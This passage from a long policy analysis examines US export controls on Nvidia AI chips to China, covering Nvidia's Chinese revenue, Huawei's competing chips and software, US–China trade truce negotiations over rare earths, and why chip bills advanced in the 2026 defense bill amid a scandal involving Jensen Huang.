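The best argument for allowing chip sales to China is that they could slow the development of Huawei's software. Nvidia's lead depends heavily on CUDA, the programming system that AI developers have used for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. Epoch AI, which thinks the controls have seriously slowed Huawei, accepts that they could speed up CANN's development. Developers who can only get Huawei chips find CANN's faults and help fix them, which makes the chips more attractive to other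 developers. Engineers with enough Nvidia chips have little reason to do this. Even modest sales of Nvidia's H200 could therefore slow Huawei down without taking many orders from it. Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

Limits also encourage China to remove all American technology from its products, which the CSIS commentary calls "designing out". American export controls no longer cover a product once it contains none. David Sacks worried that developing countries would run Chinese models on Huawei systems. Huawei currently has few chips to spare for those countries, and McGuire argues that H200 sales would make this outcome more likely, because Chinese companies that can use American chips at home will have more Huawei chips to install abroad.

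### Does Nvidia need Chinese revenue to pay for research?

China has become a much smaller part of Nvidia's business, as the company's annual report shows in its *Segment Information*:

| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

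These figures count sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, so they may include chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Licensed sales of H200-generation chips to China made up $2.4 billion of that, or about 2 percent. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, about three times the $9.2 billion it spent on all operating expenses, including research, so it was not short of money for research. It expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter without any data center computing sales to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*.

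Lost Chinese sales could still matter later. In August 2025 Huang put the opportunity in China at $50 billion a year, Fortune reported. At Nvidia's current gross margin of about 75 percent, that would leave about $37.5 billion a year after production costs, slightly more than its current annual operating expenses. That money would be very useful if demand elsewhere collapsed. But Huang's figure assumed that Nvidia could offer "competitive products", which today would mean Blackwells or better, and even most supporters of the H200 sales do not propose selling those. The argument is stronger for AMD, which has less money to fall back on.

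While chips are scarce, Nvidia can also sell other customers much of what it does not sell to China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, because both chips use the same memory. IFP calculated that the delayed B200s would together have 1.7 times the processing performance of the exported H200s. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase supply at all. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers reached $390 billion in October 2026, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to long-term memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If those contracts lead to enough new memory factories, sales to China will delay fewer chips for American customers.

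### Does dependence give Washington leverage?

Chinese companies depend on Nvidia, especially its software, and a sudden cutoff would hurt those in the middle of a large project. But Washington can use that dependence only if it is willing to stop sales, and buyers who expect a cutoff will prepare for it. After Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 and then allowed them again, Beijing told companies not to buy it.

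The leverage also applies only to future deliveries. If China installed 880,000 H200s and Washington then stopped sales, the chips would keep running for years, though their owners might struggle to get repairs and software updates. Washington would have lost much of its leverage as the chips shipped. A steady flow of small deliveries would preserve more of it than one large batch, but the January rule sets no yearly limit.

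The premise that chip sales keep China dependent on the United States is also in tension with the warning about Huawei. If Huawei can soon replace Nvidia, China will not stay dependent for long, and if it cannot, refusing to sell will seriously hurt Chinese AI, as supporters of limits want. Sacks could answer that Huawei will catch up only if Washington keeps Nvidia out of China. That would require American sales to weaken Beijing's determination to build its own chip industry, and there is little sign so far that they do.

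### Which findings would change the balance?

China's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most important figure to watch. Epoch AI's model uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. If CXMT gets there a year early and most of the memory works, limits on American chips will have less effect, and Huawei will be able to supply many more of the customers that Nvidia has lost.

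Huawei's orders after the H200 deliveries of August to October 2026 would directly test the argument for selling American chips to China. If Chinese companies canceled Huawei orders or stopped adapting their software to its chips, Sacks was right that American sales hold Huawei back. If Huawei still sold every chip it could make, the H200s only added to China's supply. The deliveries were small and soon stopped, so the result may be hard to interpret.

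Better information about how Chinese companies trained their leading models would help explain why the gap with American models is small. If the companies used mostly Huawei chips, Congress has less to gain from banning Nvidia's. If they rented Blackwells in Malaysia, rules on remote access could matter more than another limit on direct sales.

The long-term case for sales would be much stronger if Huawei succeeds with "LogicFolding", its plan to stack one layer of processor on another so that it no longer needs the most advanced machines. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip of this kind in 2030. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and therefore less likely to contain a defect. If 70 percent of phone chips work, the same rate of defects would leave only about 12 percent of large AI chips working. A stack needs two good layers:

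- Phone chips: 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 49 percent of stacks work
- Large AI chips: 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 1 percent of stacks work

Huawei can improve these odds by testing the layers before joining them, using smaller chips, and reducing defects. American controls do not cover most of the machines that join the layers, so China can still import them.

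## How do chip bills and trade talks with Beijing affect each other?

Since mid-2025 the United States and China have each eased some export controls in return for the other doing the same. China's main leverage is its dominance in rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, machinery and weapons. The bills in Congress would take away the president's power over some American controls while he is still negotiating over a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027. Beijing has threatened to retaliate if the bills pass. As of December 4, 2026, there was no public evidence that it had retaliated against a pending bill or that an American negotiator had used one as leverage.

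### How export controls became negotiable

On a visit to Beijing in August 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said Chinese officials had asked her to reduce controls on technology and she had refused. "We don't negotiate on matters of national security," she said, according to Fortune (2023). But she agreed to exchange information about the controls.

Washington stopped treating export controls as non-negotiable in 2025. In April, after Trump announced new tariffs, China restricted exports of seven rare earths, and American manufacturers had trouble getting magnets. Bloomberg Law's *US Makes Export Controls Negotiable as Part of China Trade Talks* (2025) dates the change to the London talks that June. Describing the American tactic on television, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that when China played its rare earth card, "we put in ours", as quoted in Transport Topics' *Export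 Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*.

Officials gave conflicting accounts of what they had offered China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate subcommittee in June that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths", Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. In July, Lutnick said the United States had offered to lift its controls on Nvidia's H20 if China loosened its limits on magnets. Bessent himself later described the control as a bargaining tool, which is also hard to reconcile with his testimony.

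According to Export Compliance Daily, Lutnick argued that the H20 was a minor concession because it was by then only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and comparable to Huawei's best. Critics worried more about the precedent. The risk analysis firm RANE (2025) expected China to press for more once Washington had shown that technology controls were negotiable.

In a letter to Lutnick, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) objected that the law authorizes export controls to protect national security and further foreign policy, not to serve as bargaining chips. This legal argument is weaker than it first appears, because a president could say that securing a supply of magnets is foreign policy. A court is unlikely to settle the question because ECRA limits judicial review.

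### The subsidiaries rule and the Busan truce

The Entity List normally leaves out a listed company's subsidiaries unless BIS names them too. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, which covers foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains how the ownership test works:

- BIS adds stakes together, so a company is covered if one listed firm owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent.
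- Control without ownership is not enough. A listed firm could own 49 percent of a company and appoint its board without bringing it under the rule.
- The restrictions pass down a chain of companies. If a listed firm owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, both are covered, even though the listed firm's indirect share of B is only 25 percent.

On October 9, less than three weeks after the rule came out, China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both measures when they met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The main terms appear in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025):

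| Subject | What China promised | What the United States promised |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspend the October 9 rare earth controls and issue general licenses for several minerals | Suspend the subsidiaries rule for one year |
| Tariffs | Suspend the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 4, 2025 | Cut tariffs by 10 percentage points and hold off on higher ones until November 10, 2026 |
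| Shipping | Withdraw its retaliation over an American shipping investigation | Suspend measures based on that investigation for one year |
| Other | Buy soybeans, curb fentanyl ingredients and end investigations of American chip companies | None listed |

The White House was too optimistic when it described the general licenses as the "de facto removal" of mineral controls that China had imposed since 2023. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, pointed out a year later that China still required licenses and still banned exports to the US military, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

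Four Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, objected that Trump had given up a security measure to get a quick deal. *Wyden, Schumer, Warren, and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, warned that blacklisted companies could again get American technology through a loophole.

AI chips do not seem to have been part of the Busan deal. Despite speculation that Trump would offer Nvidia's Blackwell chips, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two leaders had not specifically discussed them, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). Trump approved sales of the H200 chip 39 days after the deal. No public document shows that China gave anything in return, and US officials attribute the approval to Huang's phone call to Trump. The largest loosening of chip controls so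 far may therefore have had little to do with the trade talks.

### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and they expect to meet again in December. Chip controls caused tension around each meeting but were rarely an announced subject.

The US and China agreed in Beijing in May on Chinese purchases of farm goods and Boeing jets and on a Board of Trade for non-sensitive products, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* quotes Greer as saying afterward that they "did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting". But Reuters reported that Chinese officials had raised the MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking tools, in preparatory meetings (TimesLIVE, *China criticises US chip equipment bill in run-up to Beijing talks*, 2026).

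When Xi visited Washington in September, the leaders extended the truce by two months, to January 10, 2027. Bessent called the extra time a "compliance period" to test whether China would keep its promise to buy farm goods. The United States refused to negotiate its semiconductor controls, according to the Cyprus Mail commentary *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026), and the leaders made no progress on rare earths. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the White House said the two sides were still working to restore shipments to "appropriate levels".

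BIS carried out its part of the extension on November 5 by suspending the subsidiaries rule through January 10, 2027. It gave no substantive reason for the suspension besides the extension, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). On November 16, BIS tightened other controls with its rule on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad.

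Trump arrived in Shenzhen two days later for his third meeting with Xi. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official summary mentioned AI chips. But in a Fox News interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States could allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

The next meeting is planned for the Group of 20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Sky News Arabia reports that Washington still accuses Beijing of breaking its promise to ease rare earth supplies.

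### Bessent and Rubio against Lutnick

Trump's cabinet disagrees about how far to risk the trade truce for tighter chip controls. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted to limit China's access to chips, while Lutnick was more sympathetic to Nvidia's case for selling them. Bessent publicly faulted the Commerce Department for not cracking down on Megaspeed, according to Mint.

Bessent does not clearly belong to either camp. In 2025 he defended using the H20 control as a bargaining tool, but a year later his department helped write the rule on remote access. He may think that whether to trade or keep a control depends on the timing, or he may have changed his mind. He and Rubio sat beside Trump in Shenzhen days after their departments' rule came out. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as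 long as you and I are in charge".

Trump has defended Lutnick for not being tougher on China, arguing that it would make no sense to antagonize Beijing during trade talks. There is a practical case for this caution, since American factories were short of magnets in 2025 and still depend on Chinese supplies. The administration seems to have followed the same reasoning for much of the past two years. In July 2025, the researcher Winter-Levy said officials were hesitant to add controls on chipmaking equipment for fear of restarting the trade war (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Reuters described a similar reluctance to issue new technology rules in May 2026.

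The trouble with Trump's argument is that the talks have no obvious end. He said after Busan that the two countries would renegotiate the deal every year. If officials avoid new controls whenever talks are under way, they may never impose any.

US officials told Mint that Trump was unlikely to change course without pressure. Lutnick will have to defend the policy before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, two days after the Miami summit is due to end.

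### Why did Beijing discourage chip purchases?

Relaxing the controls on AI chips had been one of China's biggest requests for years, according to The Japan Times (2025). Yet when Washington allowed exports of the H20 in July 2025, Beijing told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. After Trump approved exports of the H200 that December, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told technology companies to pause their orders. They later gave some companies conditional approval, and reportedly required them to buy Chinese chips as well, Khawam wrote in March 2026.

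Some analysts think Beijing turned down the H20 to hold out for better chips. Chris McGuire, the former US official, said the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" because Chinese companies badly needed computing power. Trump offered China the H200 within five months, which is consistent with this view, but it is not known whether the refusal influenced his offer.

The other explanation is that Beijing wanted to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from competition. The reported requirement to buy domestic chips supports this view, as do later statements from Chinese companies. Alibaba and Tencent told investors in late 2026 that Chinese AI developers would increasingly have to rely on Chinese chips, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next Qwen model on its own chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological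 iron curtain' through export curbs*. But American restrictions were also tightening by then, so these companies may have had little choice.

Beijing began granting import licenses for the H200 in the summer of 2026. AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks China was trying to get the best foreign chips it could while building up its own industry. That explanation fits the evidence better than either motive alone. If Beijing had only wanted to protect Huawei, it would have had no reason to let the H200s in, and if it was holding out for Blackwells, it gave in without getting them.

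Beijing's caution can also make a chip concession worth less in the talks. If China will buy only limited numbers of an American chip, Washington cannot expect much in return for allowing the sale, and Congress gives up less leverage by banning it.

### Would a law take away something Trump could offer?

David Sacks has objected that the AI OVERWATCH Act would weaken Trump's position against China. He is right in one respect, because a president cannot offer China chips that a statute forbids him to license. The version cleared in December would forbid licenses for Blackwell-class chips.

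It is harder to find a concession that the ban would have blocked so far. Greer said Blackwells did not come up at Busan, and Trump has repeatedly opposed selling them to China. The bill might not block even his recent suggestion, which concerns the period two to three years after November 2026, from late 2028 to late 2029. If the ban expires after 18 months, in mid-2028, it will end before that period begins.

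The bills would also let Trump keep most of the concessions he has made to Beijing. He could still suspend the subsidiaries rule, because none of the three bills is known to address it. He could probably still allow H200 sales under the version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that senators put in the defense bill. Warren's separate resolution to restore the subsidiaries rule targeted the first suspension, which has expired. BIS extended the suspension through a new rule, so opponents would probably need a new resolution. The extension ends a week after the new Congress meets.

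The MATCH Act could further limit what Trump can offer Beijing. One of the administration's informal concessions has been its reluctance to impose new controls, especially on chipmaking tools. The House version of the bill would make controls on foreign toolmakers largely automatic when allies do not act. If the final text does the same, Trump could find it hard to promise Beijing that he would not restrict those sales.

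Supporters of a statutory ban can argue that it would help negotiators by giving China less to gain from withholding minerals. Beijing has no reason to cut off gallium to obtain Blackwells if it knows the president cannot supply them. This holds for the banned chips, but Beijing could use the same pressure to seek other concessions, such as lower tariffs or fewer arms sales to Taiwan. Trump has already held up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan to avoid a confrontation with Xi, according to Mint.

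### Can negotiators say their hands are tied?

A negotiator with less freedom can sometimes get a better deal, an idea the economist Thomas Schelling made famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Greer, for example, could refuse a Chinese request for Blackwells by saying that Congress would never accept it. He could also warn that a pending bill, the MATCH Act, will pass unless China ships more rare earths.

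The president's refusal works only if Beijing believes he cannot overrule Congress, but his threat works only if Beijing believes he can persuade Congress to drop the bill, since otherwise China gains nothing by cooperating. Once the bill is law, he can no longer make that threat, although he could still offer to enforce the law leniently.

No public evidence shows that American negotiators have tried either tactic. When Reuters asked about the MATCH Act before the May summit, a White House official said, "We don’t get ahead of the president on pending legislation." That answer kept both tactics available, but it is not a sign of a strategy because the White House often avoids taking a position on bills.

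Senate Democrats openly tried to use the bills to influence the talks. They demanded votes on them during Xi's September visit, and Schumer said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesperson replied that the administration had the most rigorous export controls in modern history, Roll Call reported. The United States then reportedly refused to bargain over semiconductor controls at the summit. Pressure from the senators is one possible reason, but Trump also had his own reasons to avoid the subject six weeks before an election.

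Beijing has behaved as if Congress did not constrain Trump. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that China sees him as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further controls, according to NDTV. China's leaders may take the constraint from Congress more seriously in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, but the three bills may already be law by then.

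### Do the bills provoke retaliation?

Beijing has repeatedly objected to the bills. In April 2026 its commerce ministry invited American chip industry representatives to the Chinese embassy in Washington to discuss the MATCH Act and other subjects. Chinese officials also summoned US diplomats in China to complain, Reuters reported, citing a person briefed on the exchange. After senators moved in July to add the three bills to the defense bill, a Chinese embassy spokesperson said Beijing would "firmly reject" negative content about China in the legislation (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

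China can also punish companies under a decree it issued on April 13, which lets it put those who "promote or implement" improper foreign measures on a "malicious entity list". Lobbying for a bill could count as promoting it, which might expose Micron, an American memory maker that Reuters described as a driving force behind the MATCH Act. China had not announced any such listing by early December.

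China's past responses show a difference between measures that Washington had already taken and bills it was still considering:

| American step | What China did next |
|---|---|
| Wider chip controls, December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| Subsidiaries rule, September 2025 | Announced broader rare earth controls on October 9 |
| House committee approval of the MATCH Act, April 2026 | Threatened "necessary measures" if the bill became law |
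| Restrictions on Chinese companies, by August 2026 | Tightened drone exports, began a security review of imported printers and listed six American organizations |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Threatened countermeasures, then extended its suspension of the minerals ban |

China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) presented the August measures as a response to American restrictions on Chinese companies. The link between the subsidiaries rule and the October 2025 controls is less explicit, but likely given the timing and the later exchange at Busan.

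China's response to the remote access rule is the best recent evidence of how much tightening the truce can survive. Its commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later it extended the suspension of its minerals ban to January 27, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* reported. Beijing may have wanted to keep the peace until Miami, so its restraint does not guarantee it will tolerate a new law.

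On November 30 China imposed export controls on certain advanced robots and their components, citing national security. The controls may have been a response to the chip bills, or to just-announced US plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports no connection between the controls and the bills.

A bill could also make American promises less believable, because Congress might undo what the president agrees to. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after the midterm elections. But American promises were already doubtful. The Diplomat noted that several informal deals had collapsed in 2025 because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed on. It is also unclear which promise the November rule broke, because the published American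 terms from Busan do not include a pledge to avoid new chip controls. And the administration broke the supposed consensus without any help from Congress.

If the defense bill becomes law around December 20, Beijing will have about three weeks to respond before the truce expires. It could wait longer, because the MATCH Act gives allies months to act before American controls would apply to their companies. Letting the truce lapse would also hurt China. The subsidiaries rule would take effect on January 10 unless BIS suspended it again, and Washington has warned that it could double the planned 20 percent tariff if the talks collapse.

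## Why did the bills fail in the 2025 defense bill and advance in 2026?

In December 2025, congressional negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the annual defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. A year later, House and Senate leaders agreed to include three other chip bills in the next defense bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Support for these bills had been growing since Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China, but the leaders backed them publicly only after Democrats won the November 2026 elections. As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not voted on the final text.

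### How does a measure get into the defense bill?

The House and Senate Armed Services committees first write their chambers' versions of the defense bill. The House committee approved its 2026 bill 44 to 12 on June 4, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Other committees handle export controls, so sponsors usually try to add chip measures later.

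In the House, members submit floor amendments to the Rules Committee, where the Speaker's party holds most of the seats. The committee decides which amendments get a vote. In July 2026 it refused, for the second time in a month, to allow a vote on Rep. Thomas Massie's amendment to remove a section on military cooperation with Israel, according to Truthout's *House Committee Blocks Push to Strip Pentagon Bill of Israel Integration Measure*. Massie could only vote against the bill and the rule for debating it.

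Senators mostly amend the defense bill through the manager's amendment, a package of proposals that the senators in charge of the bill have cleared with both parties. Adding the package often requires unanimous consent, so a single senator can sometimes keep a proposal out by objecting.

The leaders of the two Armed Services committees then settle the final text in private. In recent years they have often skipped the formal conference committee and put the agreed text into an unrelated bill. This lets them drop a measure that one chamber has passed or add one that neither has. By custom, they first consult the chairs of the committees responsible for the subject. For chip exports, those are Rep. Brian Mast of House Foreign Affairs and Sen. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs Senate Banking.

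| Stage | Who can keep a measure out |
|---|---|
| Armed Services committees | The chair, or a majority of the committee |
| House floor | The Rules Committee |
| Senate floor | One senator, by objecting to a package, or 41 senators who refuse to let debate begin |
| Private negotiation | An Armed Services leader, a party leader or the chair of the responsible committee |
| Final passage | A majority of either chamber, but only by defeating the whole bill |
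| President | The president, but only by vetoing the whole bill |

One person can stop a measure most easily in the private negotiation, because nobody has to vote against it or explain why it was dropped. Party leaders could overrule a chair such as Scott, but they seldom want to, since every chair has an interest in preserving the custom.

### How did negotiators drop the GAIN AI Act?

The Senate passed its 2025 defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 to 20 that October, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). The vote is weak evidence of support for the act, because a senator who disliked it had little reason to reject a very large bill that also covered military pay and weapons programs.

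Eastland reported that Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove the act. Sen. Jim Banks, the act's lead sponsor, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Huang met Trump and Republican senators in early December 2025 and told reporters on Capitol Hill that the bill was "detrimental" to the United States.

Negotiators released the final text on December 7 without the GAIN AI Act, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). A report from The Hill, copied on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025), also mentioned White House resistance. Neither account identifies who insisted on removing the act. Nvidia and the White House both wanted it left out, so it is hard to know whether either could have defeated it alone.

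The negotiators were willing to restrict other business with China. Scott told Fox News Digital that he had fought for the bill's China provisions, including a system for restricting American investment in sensitive Chinese technologies (Fox Business, *Scott pushes 'aggressive posture against China,' focusing on chips, AI*). That suggests the GAIN AI Act failed because of opposition to that act in particular.

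Trump announced the H200 sales on December 8, the day after the defense bill's text came out. He signed the bill on December 18. According to *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Wilson, 2025), this was the 65th year in a row that an NDAA had become law. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on the day of the signing.

### How far had the 2026 bills advanced before the scandal?

The three bills had strong committee support months before Congress began asking about Huang's private life. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January and the MATCH Act 36 to 8 in April, and it also approved a version of the Chip Security Act. These votes were on the chip bills themselves, while the Senate's 77–20 vote was on the 2025 defense bill as a whole.

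In June, Mast offered the AI OVERWATCH Act as an amendment to the House defense bill, and Rep. Bill Huizenga offered the Chip Security Act. On June 30, the House rejected the rule for debating the bill, 198 to 224, with 14 Republicans joining every Democrat, according to Defense Daily's *House Heads For Recess Without Moving On NDAA After Procedural Vote Fails*. The House passed the bill on July 22, 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill contained nothing comparable to the chip ban senators were proposing, so Mast's amendment had not made it in.

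By July 15 all three bills were due to go into the manager's amendment, according to a news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office. The item described this as a sign of broad support among senior senators and party leaders. But a day earlier, Democrats had kept the Senate from starting debate on the defense bill; the vote to proceed was 50 to 46, ten short of the 60 needed. They objected to the war with Iran and the bill's cost, not to the chip measures.

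Kasanmascheff reported that on November 23 the chip ban was still only part of a proposed Senate amendment, so it had made less formal progress than the GAIN AI Act, which the full Senate had passed a year earlier.

At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that both chipmakers were still asking the administration to get the provisions removed or softened, as Nvidia had done in 2025.

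### What did the scandal reveal about export controls?

The scandal began on October 29, when *The New York Times* reported on Jensen Huang's close relationship with Alice Huang. According to Lau and colleagues, she had been an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, and US intelligence officials considered her a Chinese asset. Beijing denies this, and some US officials doubt the evidence.

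Huang acknowledged the relationship on November 8 and resigned four days later. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him by November 23, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors. Trump's involvement made the affair a dispute about the administration as well as the company. On November 23, Schumer cited the reinstatement as a reason for Congress to act on chip exports.

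House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on December 1. In his written statement, he denied that Nvidia had broken the law or sold restricted chips to anyone it thought would divert them, and he said he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy. He accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China anyway, according to Rep. Gregory Meeks, cited in The Business Times.

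A company can break export law without being certain that a buyer will divert its chips, because the export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look at the facts. So when Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness", he was also describing a possible legal case against Nvidia. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Mast said Huang most often answered that he did not recall or did not know.

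Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, testified the next day. Lawmakers said he had contradicted Jensen Huang and left them doubting the company's compliance checks, which Mast compared to those of a video game chip company. Meeks said Teter also testified that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China, which Jensen Huang had not mentioned. Nvidia declined to comment. The House sessions were private, so these accounts come from lawmakers, several of whom were trying to pass chip restrictions that week.

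In public testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Huang said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". He also said the most advanced chips should go to American companies, the main idea of the GAIN AI Act. When Banks asked why Nvidia had fought that bill, Huang said he didn't know its details and did not recall calling it detrimental.

The committee ended the hearing with an unopposed voice vote to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he fails to appear on December 17, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump gets taste of more aggressive Congress* (2026).

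All three bills benefited from the testimony, though it was more relevant to some than to others. If customers diverted chips without Nvidia noticing, that is a reason to track chips, as the Chip Security Act would require. The testimony is less relevant to the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on Blackwell licenses, because Commerce was already refusing those, and it has almost no bearing on foreign chipmaking machines, which the third bill covers.

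### What changed between the two years?

| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | The three chip bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate floor | Passed within the defense bill | In a proposed amendment, with no vote by November 23 |
| Huang in early December | Met Trump and Republican senators | Testified to House and Senate committees |
| White House | Backed the effort to remove the act | Reportedly willing to support some measures |
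| Private negotiation | Negotiators dropped the act | Party leaders and Scott approved the bills |

The H200 decision probably explains most of the progress before the scandal. During the GAIN AI debate, lawmakers argued about what Commerce might license. After Trump approved the H200, they could point to a specific chip far more powerful than anything Nvidia had been allowed to sell China since 2023. The House committee voted six weeks later, and even Mast, who had defended the decision, had written a bill to limit such sales.

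The AI OVERWATCH Act was also easier for the president to accept because its ban on Blackwell sales matched his stated policy. The Senate version appeared to leave more room for H200 sales than the bill Banks and Warren had introduced in April. Nvidia had less current business in China to protect than in 2025. By late 2026 it had stopped shipping licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, though it could still object to losing future sales.

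None of this guaranteed that the bills would survive the private negotiation. The GAIN AI Act had also reached that stage with bipartisan support, and it had already passed the Senate. The difference in 2026 was how the people who could have removed the bills responded. The public signs that their position had changed all date from November or later.

House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" for limits on November 12, the day Huang resigned, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits very likely, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries also supported adding them to the defense bill. Scott approved the three bills on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, so that hearing cannot have persuaded him. The closed testimony earlier in the week might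 have.

The effects of the scandal and the election are hard to separate because the first story about Alice Huang appeared five days before Americans voted. After the election, Republicans who wanted their own version of the chip legislation had a few weeks to pass it, because Democrats could write it themselves from January. The election also made Republicans less afraid of Trump. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes Senate Republicans warming in early December to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran. That proposal had nothing to do with Nvidia, which suggests that Republicans would have been more willing to defy the president on chips even without the scandal.

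But the scandal better explains why they chose this subject. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but they may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills rather than chip exports. The scandal also damaged Huang, the bills' most effective opponent. In 2025 he could lobby senators in private as the head of a company most of them admired. By December 2026 Sen. Pete Ricketts was telling him in public, "I don't believe a single word that you're saying."

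I think the bills would have had a fair chance without the scandal, given how far they had come by July, but I doubt all three would have gone through with so few changes.

### Did rival companies and advocacy groups matter?

Some companies wanted tighter limits for their own reasons. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that not selling chips to China was the right strategy. He argued that sales would help China's chip industry. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that a ban would help it, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Both men have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, which would be stronger with more Nvidia chips.

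Nvidia had been the main opponent of the GAIN AI Act. In 2026 opponents had to fight three bills that affected companies differently. Micron reportedly pushed for the MATCH Act, and both Micron and American toolmakers stood to gain from that bill's limits on their foreign competitors. The industry therefore had no single position on the package, although all three bills faced significant opposition in the tech industry, according to the July news item on Banks's site.

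Advocacy groups campaigned in both years, so their work alone cannot explain the different outcomes. Americans for Responsible Innovation urged negotiators to keep the GAIN AI Act in the 2025 bill, without success. Such groups probably helped by having arguments and draft text ready when lawmakers wanted to act. They also had reason to sound confident about passage. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He gave that estimate before news of Scott's approval came out.

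### Where does the White House stand?

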